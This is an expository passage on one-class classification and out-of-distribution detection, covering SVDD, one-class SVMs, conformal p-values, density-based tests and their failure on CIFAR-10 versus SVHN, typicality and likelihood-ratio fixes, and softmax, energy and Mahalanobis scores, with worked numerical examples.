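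When the boundary is a sphere, the choice of units affects which objects it accepts. Suppose four apples have widths of 6, 8, 7 and 7 centimetres and weights of 160, 160, 140 and 180 grams. The smallest circle around them has its centre at (7, 160) and a radius of 20. It accepts a 160-gram object that is 17 centimetres wide, because the object is 10 units from the centre. If the widths are in millimetres, the radius is still 20, but the object is 100 units from the centre and the circle rejects it. Ruff and colleagues warn that measurements with a wide range of values can dominate distances and hide outliers, so analysts usually standardize the measurements first.

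Target classes are rarely round, even after standardizing. Tax and Duin get more flexible boundaries from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Using kernel values in place of ordinary inner products puts the sphere in a different space, called the feature space. In the original space the boundary can then bend or split into separate islands. With the Gaussian kernel, the resulting rule accepts a new input x if

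Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ) ≥ t

The sum is a weighted average of the similarities between x and the training inputs. Training finds the weights aᵢ and the threshold t. Most weights are usually zero, and the training inputs with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

The kernel width s strongly affects the result. Suppose the training data are two points, 0 and 10. Each gets a weight of ½, and the boundary passes through both, so the threshold equals their score.

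| Width s | Score at 0 and 10 | Score at 5 | Decision at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.002 | reject |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.78 | accept |

An input at 5 could be a target input that the sample missed, or it could be an outlier. Held-out target data can show that the kernel is so narrow that it rejects too many target inputs, but only outliers can show that it is too wide. Some researchers generate artificial outliers to choose the width, which makes the assumption of uniformity explicit.

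### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, used a plane instead of a sphere. Their one-class support vector machine places the training data in a feature space and looks for the plane that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. It minimizes

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) × Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

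Here φ(x) is the position of x in the feature space, w is a vector perpendicular to the plane, n is the number of training inputs, and ρ/‖w‖ is the distance from the origin to the plane. The classifier accepts x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is at least ρ.

The method uses the origin in place of the missing outliers. This is fairly reasonable with a Gaussian kernel, because an input that resembles none of the training data has an inner product of almost zero with all of them, while the origin's is exactly zero. With other kernels it can fail badly. If the target inputs are numbers from 4 to 6 and the method uses them without a kernel, the boundary is a threshold at 4, so the classifier accepts any larger number, even 1,000. *One-Class Classification* calls this dependence on the origin "the problem of origin".

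The parameter ν is easier to interpret than C. It is an upper limit on the share of training inputs outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors. With 200 training inputs and a ν of 0.05, at most 10 inputs lie outside the boundary, and at least 10 are support vectors, which lie on the boundary or outside it. SVDD has the same property if C = 1/(νn), where n is the number of training inputs.

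The two methods give the same classifier whenever k(x, x) is the same for every input, as it is with the Gaussian kernel. All inputs then lie on a sphere centered at the origin of the feature space, so a plane and a ball can cut the same cap from it.

Neither method necessarily finds the minimum-volume set. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) notes that both can limit false alarms without guaranteeing that the region is close to the smallest one. Proofs that the region approaches the right one exist for Gaussian kernels, but they require a well-calibrated kernel width and apply only as the sample size grows without limit.

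The boundary is also specific to one value of ν. Qian and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine with ν = 0.03 on 1,000 points from two overlapping clusters, and its boundary followed the density well. But when they raised the threshold to make the classifier stricter, the new boundaries were smaller copies of the original and did not close in on the two peaks. A user who wants a different false alarm rate therefore has to train the classifier again.

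### Deep SVDD and pretrained features

Distances between raw images are a poor guide to what the images show. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. Deep SVDD, which Ruff and others introduced in 2018, therefore trains a neural network φ to produce the features. Its simpler version minimizes the average squared distance from the features to a fixed centre c:

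(1/n) × Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on the network's weights

The outlier score of a new input is the distance between the network's output and the centre c. But a network can reduce this distance to zero by outputting c for every input, a failure researchers call collapse. If the last layer multiplies everything by zero and then adds c, for example, all training images and outliers map to c.

One remedy is to remove the layers' bias terms, so that a network with zero weights outputs zero instead of c. Others include penalizing features that vary too little, requiring the network to reconstruct its input, and training on some outliers. These measures can prevent complete collapse, but partial collapse is harder to prevent. The basic objective uses no outliers, so training doesn't encourage the network to keep features that would distinguish them from the target class.

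Pretrained networks avoid much of this problem because they have already learned to tell many kinds of object apart, typically on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The simplest method leaves the network unchanged, computes features for the target images, and scores a new image by the distance from its features to the nearest target features. *CA²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2020 study with showing that this method beats many one-class methods trained from scratch. Later methods adjust the pretrained features to the target class, and some use the Deep SVDD objective, stopping training early to prevent collapse.

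This kind of classifier is one-class only in its last step. Its features are learned from examples of many other classes, so the people who assembled the pretraining data supplied part of the coverage. An outlier from one of those classes is not entirely new to the network. Features are also a transformation of the inputs, like the logarithm in the mineral example, so the choice of features changes which outliers the smallest region will exclude.

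### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate

Every scoring method needs a threshold. Training inputs are a poor basis for choosing it because the model was fitted to them, so they tend to score lower than new target inputs. It is better to hold out some target data, called the calibration set, and compare each new input's score with the scores in that set.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a precise form of this comparison. If higher scores indicate outliers, the conformal p-value of a new input is

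p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. The test rejects the input if p is at most α.

For example, a laboratory has 19 calibration scores, of which the three highest are 3.1, 2.8 and 2.5, and sets α to 10%. A new sample scores 2.9. One calibration score is higher, so p is 2/20 = 0.10, and the test rejects the sample. A sample scoring 2.6 would have a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15, and the test would accept it.

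If the new sample belongs to the target class and comes from the same distribution as the calibration samples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The test rejects the sample only if its score is in the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. This guarantee holds for any target distribution and any scoring method. A small laboratory is limited in how strict it can make the test, because with n calibration samples p is never below 1/(n + 1). A false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration samples.

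**No such guarantee exists for the miss rate.** The counting argument applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and outliers come from a different one. A detector that outputs a random number regardless of its input still has a 10% false alarm rate, but it misses 90% of outliers. A detector that consistently gives outliers lower scores than target inputs would also have a 10% false alarm rate, and it would miss every outlier.

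The false alarm guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues show that the actual rate varies between sets, following a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 calibration inputs and an α of 10%, the actual rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 inputs, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely. They also give a correction that protects a chosen share of users, such as 90%, from an unlucky calibration set. It makes the test more cautious by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

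When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Among 10,000 inputs with 10 outliers, an α of 1% gives about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below a chosen level α, again on average over calibration sets. The procedure flags the inputs with the k smallest of the m p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m. To flag exactly ten of the 10,000 inputs at a level of 10%, all ten would need p-values of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

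Calibration data may also contain unnoticed outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that these usually make the test too cautious, because their high scores raise the p-values of other inputs. Suppose 4 of 99 calibration inputs are outliers that score higher than any target input. At an α of 5%, the test rejects an input only if at most four calibration inputs score as high or higher. The four outliers always score higher than a new target input, so that input triggers a false alarm only if it scores above all 95 genuine calibration inputs. The false alarm rate falls to 1 in 96, and the test catches fewer outliers. If the hidden outliers scored lower than the target inputs, the false alarm rate could instead rise above 5%.

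### Varied and poorly sampled target classes

The guarantee also fails if the calibration set does not represent the target class. Suppose 10% of future target inputs belong to a variety that nobody sampled, and the detector rejects 80% of those inputs. With a false alarm rate of 5% on the rest, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. The rate measured on held-out data would still be about 5%, because those data come from the same incomplete sample.

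A detector can reject rare varieties of the target class even when the training sample is representative. A 5% false alarm rate is an average over the whole class, so a detector could meet it by rejecting every member of a variety that makes up 5% of the class. The smallest region that covers the other 95% tends to leave out such sparse groups. *One-Class Classification* reports that SVDD rejects target inputs from thinly populated areas when density varies a lot within the class. Ruff and colleagues mention the LaPerm, a rare cat breed, as an outlier among cats if "outlier" means an improbable input, but rejecting it is a false alarm if the goal is to recognize cats.

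Accepting more of a varied class means enlarging the region, which lets in more outliers. Zhang and colleagues measured this by changing the number of classes that together made up the target. They used an ImageNet-trained network called ResNet-50 and scored images by their distance to the nearest target images, with and without *CA²*, their method for adapting the features:

| Classes in the target | AUROC, unadapted | FPR95, unadapted | AUROC, *CA²* |
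|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.974 | 4.4% | 0.979 |
| 32 | 0.912 | 51.6% | 0.925 |
| 256 | 0.833 | 68.6% | 0.854 |
| 1,024 | 0.756 | 81.0% | 0.786 |

With 1,024 target classes, a threshold that accepted 95% of target images also accepted about 80% of outliers. An outlier is more likely to resemble one of the target classes when there are more of them. Networks newer than ResNet-50 would probably do better, but they have the same trade-off.

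The adaptation method must also suit the variety of the target class. Deep SVDD pulls all features toward one centre, which makes sense for a single class but can push different classes together. *CA²* instead pulls each image toward the average of its nearest neighbours, which usually belong to the same class. This raised AUROC by 0.005 with two classes and by 0.03 with 1,024, a small part of the AUROC lost to the added variety.

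## Density estimation as an outlier test

A density-based outlier test fits a probability density p(x) to the target data and rejects any input whose density is below a threshold. The density contains more information than the single boundary a one-class classifier usually draws, because it has a value for every input. If the estimate is exact, the accepted region is the minimum-volume set for its false alarm rate, and changing the threshold gives the minimum-volume set for any other rate without retraining.

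Christopher Bishop proposed this test as a safeguard for neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) and applied it to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992) had already used density estimates to reject classes absent from the training data in a NASA fault diagnosis task. Bishop's test detected a class it had not been trained on, but Morningstar, Ham and colleagues suspect in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that this was a coincidence or depended on the small number of measurements, which they put at 16.

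### The missing half of the ratio

Let q(x) be the density of outliers and π the share of inputs that are outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is an outlier is

P(outlier | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

For a given π, the probability that x is an outlier depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, rejecting the inputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest possible miss rate at any chosen false alarm rate. We can estimate p from target data, but not q. Suppose 10% of inputs are outliers and p(x) is 0.05 for some input. The input has a 53% chance of being an outlier if q(x) is 0.5, but about a 1% chance if q(x) is 0.005.

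A density test ranks inputs correctly if q is the same everywhere, since the ratio is then highest where p is lowest. This again assumes that outliers are evenly spread, and whether they are depends on the scale of measurement. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density is therefore not enough. For example, an analyst could replace a measurement with its percentile among target inputs. Target inputs would then be spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they would all have the same density and the test could not rank them. The ratio would stay the same, because a change of scale multiplies p and q by the same factor at each input.

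Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate the problem with targets from N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers from N(2, 1). The ratio of outlier density to target density, q(x)/p(x), is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best test rejects only large values. With a 5% false alarm rate, it rejects values above 1.645 and misses 36% of outliers. At the same false alarm rate, the density test rejects values below −1.96 or above 1.96 and misses 48%. Half of its false alarms come from low values, where outliers rarely occur. At −2.2, for example, the target density is about 600 times the outlier density.

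The density test does have an advantage if nobody knows where the outliers are. The table compares the AUROC of the two tests when the outliers come from N(2, 1) and when they come from somewhere else:

| Actual outliers | Ratio test designed for N(2, 1) | Density test |
|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1) | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| N(−2, 1) | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| N(0, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The density test works equally well on either side, but it does worse than chance in the bottom row. Those outliers cluster around 0, where the target density is highest, so they usually look more normal than the targets.

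### House numbers and CIFAR-10

Something like the bottom row happened with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new examples. One was Glow, a "flow" model that turns an image into a set of simpler random numbers through reversible steps, so the image's density can be calculated exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and then gave it images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

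Researchers report the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of measurements. A lower figure means a higher density, or "likelihood".

| Training data | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

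A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the density. A test that rejects low densities would accept nearly all the house numbers. When Morningstar and colleagues repeated the comparison with Glow, the AUROC was 0.064.

The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and with variational autoencoders. Stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so the effect was not symmetric.

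### Three explanations

In high dimensions, the region around a distribution's densest point can hold almost no probability mass, so samples can be very unlike that point. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence would practically never occur, because vastly more sequences have about 900 heads. Similarly, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but its samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, nearly all between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about e^1,536 times the density at a typical sample.

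House numbers may be a similar case. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate images that look like house numbers, even though they give house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images. The FashionMNIST model gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it also never generated.

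In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to the simplicity of the images. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels to make simpler images, which tended to get higher likelihoods.

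Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a formula that explains why. If outliers follow a distribution Q and the model is P, then

average log-likelihood of outliers = −D(Q‖P) − H(Q)

D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model describes the outliers. H(Q) is their entropy, which measures how varied they are. Suppose the target data have an entropy of 8 bits and the model is perfect, so their average log-likelihood is −8. Outliers with a divergence of 4 bits and an entropy of 3 bits would have a higher average, −7. House numbers are probably much less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their low entropy could outweigh the divergence.

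**Model misfit.** Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that the models are inaccurate. If no house number could appear among the target images, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that misfit may be part of the problem, because D(Q‖P) would be infinite if the two distributions did not overlap, and actual models do not behave that way.

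The failure also occurs in simpler models than deep networks. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its AUROC on house numbers was only 0.02. This does not rule out misfit, because a Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs. The explanations are compatible. Any real model gives some density to images that could never occur in the target class, and the first two explanations may explain why simple images get so much of it.

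### Typicality tests

If house numbers have unusually high likelihoods, a test could reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues do this for a batch of M inputs. They average −log p(x) over the batch and reject the whole batch if

| average of −log p(x) − H | > ε

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set ε, the method draws many batches of size M from held-out target data and measures how far the batch averages of −log p(x) usually are from H.

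With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of two-image batches of house numbers, all ten-image batches of house numbers, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But testing in batches is only useful if the images in each batch are all targets or all outliers, and a classifier in use often receives a mixture. Morningstar and colleagues applied the test to single images and got an AUROC of 0.870 on house numbers.

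The test assumes that outliers have an unusual likelihood, which is not always true. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new portraits. Larger batches could not help, because the CIFAR-10 average was even closer to H than the portrait average.

Typicality also depends on which property the test measures. Li and colleagues consider the centre of the high-dimensional Gaussian. This point is highly atypical if the test measures distance from the centre, because samples are about √d away, but perfectly typical if it measures the average of the coordinates, which is zero at the centre and close to zero for samples. The target data do not determine which property will reveal an outlier.

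### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Another fix replaces the unknown outlier density q with a second model. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) to identify bacteria from DNA. Researchers keep discovering new bacteria, and Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown ones.

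A model trained on sequences from known bacteria detected new bacteria poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and says little about whether a sequence is from a known class. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a background model on the same sequences after randomly changing some of the letters, typically 10–20%. The changes destroy distinctive patterns but leave much of the overall composition. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, as in this made-up example:

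| Sequence | Target model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacterium | −120 | −135 | 15 |
| New bacterium | −115 | −116 | 1 |

On its own, the target model gives the new bacterium a higher likelihood. But the difference is larger for the known bacterium, because the target model has learned only that bacterium's patterns. In the real experiment, using this difference raised the AUROC to 0.755.

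The method assumes that outliers share the background of the target data but differ in their patterns. It may also need some outliers for tuning. Ren and colleagues chose settings such as the fraction of altered letters using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, then tested the method on bacteria discovered later. They report that simulated outliers can also be used to choose that fraction.

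Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an image compressor, such as PNG. A compressor is a rough density model because it can shorten the files of some images only by lengthening those of others. Their score subtracts the compressed size from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits, so simplicity alone no longer makes an image look normal. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods too, and the corrected score performed about as well as the best other methods based on generative models.

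Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that such ratios help because the entropy of the outliers appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels. This leaves the difference between two divergences, so the background model has to describe the outliers at least about as well as it describes the target data. This assumption about q can fail. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the compressor method raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 model on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.86. With TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, as the target and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the method's AUROC was only 0.39.

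### Density of states

Morningstar and colleagues measure several properties instead of choosing one. For Glow, the log-likelihood is the log density of the numbers with a simpler distribution that Glow converts the image into, plus a correction for how much the conversion stretches or shrinks the space around the image. If target images typically have terms of −10 and 4, an outlier with terms of −14 and 8 has the same log-likelihood, −6, but both of its terms are unusual.

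The method, called density of states estimation, works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on the target data.
2. Calculate several statistics for each training image. For Glow, these are the two terms and their sum.
3. Estimate the density of each statistic among the training images.
4. Add up the log densities of a new image's statistics, and reject the image if the total is too low.

The table shows the AUROC of this method and three others, all using Glow:

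| Target → outliers | Density | Typicality | Background ratio | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.914 | 0.976 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.323 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 |

The background ratio did no better than plain density here, though Morningstar and colleagues think it might work better with other kinds of model. Typicality did worse than plain density on the CelebA portraits because the outliers' likelihoods were mostly low, and a test that flags high likelihoods as well as low ones is weaker in that case.

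Density of states estimation is also a density test, but it uses three statistics instead of 3,072 pixel values. It assumes that outliers have an unusual value of at least one of these statistics. That was true of house numbers and portraits, but hardly at all of CIFAR-100, whose images are near outliers because they are similar small photographs of other kinds of object. Researchers already knew that house numbers were a problem when they designed these repairs, so good results on house numbers are weaker evidence about outliers that nobody has examined.

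High scores on these image pairs do not show that a model recognizes objects. Wang and colleagues used a linear formula to predict each pixel from earlier ones, then checked whether the prediction errors were correlated. This test reached an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the target. It probably responds to texture, since a linear formula can capture very little of what a photograph shows.

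### Better density models can be worse detectors

Improving a density model need not reduce these problems, as Li and colleagues show in their one-dimensional example. The perfect model of the targets, N(0, 1), has an AUROC of 0.86 against outliers from N(2, 1). A wrong model, N(−3, 1), has an AUROC of 0.92, as good as the ratio test, because its density falls steadily over nearly the whole range where inputs occur. The error helps only when it shifts the model away from the outliers. If the outliers came from N(−2, 1) instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be only 0.08.

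They found a similar effect with features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with one cluster for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using the measured covariance of the features. Then they gradually replaced that covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did, the fit to the target data steadily worsened while detection of images from other classes improved.

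A likely reason is that the measured covariance, like SIMCA's distances, gives most weight to directions in which target images hardly vary. These outliers did not differ from target images mainly in those directions, though other outliers might. An engineer with only target data would have no reason to prefer the worse-fitting model.

Li and colleagues also trained flow models of different sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit detected outliers poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit reduced the AUROC. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. It detected outliers fairly well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a collection of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model could often reconstruct them accurately despite never having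 trained on them.

### Where density tests work

Density tests are most useful when each input has few measurements and outliers tend to have values that are rare in the target class. A pipeline or machine with a few well-chosen sensors may meet these conditions. With images, the tests detect some far outliers. In the experiments by Morningstar and colleagues, every Glow model detected random noise perfectly using plain density. The model trained on house numbers also detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.990, because the CIFAR-10 images were more complex than the house numbers.

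For harder cases, the choice of features matters more than the accuracy of the density estimate. Li and colleagues imagine a target class with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and a model learns the frequency of each breed, the density at a typical dog is a hundredth of that at a typical cat, so the test rates dogs as more likely to be outliers. A model that distinguishes only dogs from cats avoids this problem and is better suited to detecting other animals, but it would be the wrong model for detecting an unfamiliar breed.

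## Multi-class classifiers and open-set recognition

Many users already have a multi-class classifier that recognizes the target classes well. If it could also flag inputs that belong to none of those classes, they would not need to train a separate density model. The classifier gives a probability with each answer, and a low probability might indicate such an input.

### How softmax divides the probability

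A neural network classifier calculates one number for each known class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Softmax normalizes over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to 1 and leave nothing for "none of these". Suppose a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks receives a photograph of a dog, and the logits are 1, 6 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.7, 403.4 and 7.4, which gives probabilities of 0.7% for airplane, 97.6% for cat and 1.8% for truck. The 97.6% means only that "cat" fits much better than the other two labels.

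Ordinary training uses only images of the known classes, so it does not train the network to give an unfamiliar input three similar logits and therefore three probabilities of about a third. The probabilities can even become more extreme far from the training data. With two classes, a difference of 2 between the logits gives the more likely class a probability of 88%. Each logit is a weighted sum of the network's features, so doubling all the features doubles the difference (ignoring constant terms) and raises the probability to 98%. Doubling them again raises it to 99.97%.

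Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks with high confidence (the probability of the top class). Its confidence for dogs overlapped completely with its confidence for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups.

### Scores from the logits

The standard baseline is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which rejects an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold. Another score uses the highest logit itself. A third, the energy score, combines all the logits:

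E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

Low energy is supposed to indicate a target input. In *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, Lyu and Beksi (2026) explain that an energy function defines a density proportional to exp(−E(x)), so inputs with lower energy have a higher density. The three scores can disagree, as in this made-up example:

| Image | Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit | Energy |
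|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | 1, 2, 8 | 99.7% | 8 | −8.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | −5, −4, 2 | 99.7% | 2 | −2.0 |
| Cat sitting on a truck | 1, 7.9, 8 | 52.5% | 8 | −8.6 |

Each logit in the second row is 6 lower than in the first. Softmax cancels this difference, so MSP is the same for both images, while the other two scores differ. MSP also ranks the image of the cat on the truck as the most likely of the three to be out-of-distribution, although both objects belong to known classes.

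The energy score relies on the overall level of the logits, which the usual training loss does not directly fix. That loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit of an image leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the image's energy by that amount. Networks often produce larger logits for familiar images, but the loss does not guarantee this.

### Scores from the features

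Other methods use the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features e are from the nearest class average μ_c, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

score = min over c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class averages are (0, 0) for cats and (10, 0) for trucks. An image at (3, 1) has a score of 9/4 + 1/0.25 = 6.25 relative to cats and 16.25 relative to trucks, so its final score is the smaller of the two, 6.25. An image at (4, 0) is farther from the cat average in a straight line, but its score is only 16/4 = 4 because cats vary a lot in that direction. SIMCA's score distance makes the same kind of adjustment.

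The nearest-neighbour score, here the distance to the kth nearest training example in feature space, does not assume that each class forms a single oval cluster, but it has to search the stored training features for every new input. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports that scores based only on logits need very little computation, while the computation for Mahalanobis methods grows with the number of classes times the square of the number of features. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, that product is about 4.2 billion.

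### Uncertainty about the label is a different quantity

Li and colleagues argue that all these scores measure the wrong thing. Logit-based scores measure whether the network is uncertain about which known label to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. Both can miss an outlier that the network labels confidently and that produces ordinary features. They can also wrongly flag a target input that the network is uncertain how to label and that produces unusual features.

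A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all known classes. A good network would split its probability among the three, so MSP would treat the image as a likely outlier. ImageNet contains many such images. When Li and colleagues compared them with images from ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, the logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

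The opposite error occurs when outliers get confident labels. On the striped patterns class in the Textures collection, the logit scores did about as well as chance. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or adapted to recognize ImageNet's classes, using ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as outliers. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the highest logit, energy and entropy, so on average the detectors missed well over half of the outliers.

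They found similar results in language. A BART model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of about 95% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. This result is harder to interpret because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. SNLI's sentences differ in style, but the model can still label them correctly, so accepting them may be the right decision.

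### Dogs, cats and a detector trained on the outliers

The clearest example for feature scores is a ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537 because their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Fur and legs are enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training did not require the network to learn the differences between cats and dogs.

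To measure how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a detector on the true outliers. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of four ImageNet networks to separate target images from images in each outlier collection, then tested it on held-out images from the same sources. This "Oracle" had a representative sample of the outliers, which an ordinary detector lacks, but it still could not separate the harder outliers cleanly.

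Li and colleagues' claim that the Oracle's remaining error is irreducible is slightly too strong, because the Oracle uses only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better with the same features. But no detector that uses only those features can distinguish two images whose features are identical.

Ordinary detectors also did worse than the Oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the true outliers to choose which principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best choice depended on the outliers, so target data could not have shown which components to keep. For one network, the 32 components that worked best against ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

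### Combining scores and averaging models

Combining logits and features can help because they can fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalized MSP score to a normalized Mahalanobis score, which helped several networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Logits and features can also fail on the same input. If a network gives a dog the features of a cat, it also gives the dog the logits of a cat, because it calculates the logits from the features.

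Another approach is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. Suppose one gives a dog a 99% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 99% probability of being a truck. Each is confident, but their average is close to 50% for both classes. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement between models

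Models can disagree where the training data don't determine the answer, so their disagreement seems closer to what an outlier detector needs. However, it usually shrinks as the training set grows, even though outliers remain possible. Li and colleagues tested this with a probability distribution over the last layer of a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added target data, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single model. They kept the earlier layers fixed, so a full ensemble might behave differently, but more target data would still not show what the outliers look like.

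No adjustment to a score can help against every kind of outlier. Suppose a score ranks input x as more normal than input y, and an adjustment reverses the order. If all target inputs are x and all outliers are y, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this argument to prove that any change in the order of two inputs lowers the AUROC for some pair of distributions. They also tested a rule that moves an image's features toward a known class before scoring the image. The rule improved detection on held-out data from the source used to develop it, but consistently worsened detection on other benchmarks.

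### The case for using these scores anyway

A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity usually differs for outliers. An MSP detector with an FPR95 of 66.5% catches about a third of outliers while rejecting 5% of target images, whereas rejecting 5% of all images at random would catch only 5% of outliers. A user who already has the classifier can get this improvement with almost no extra work.

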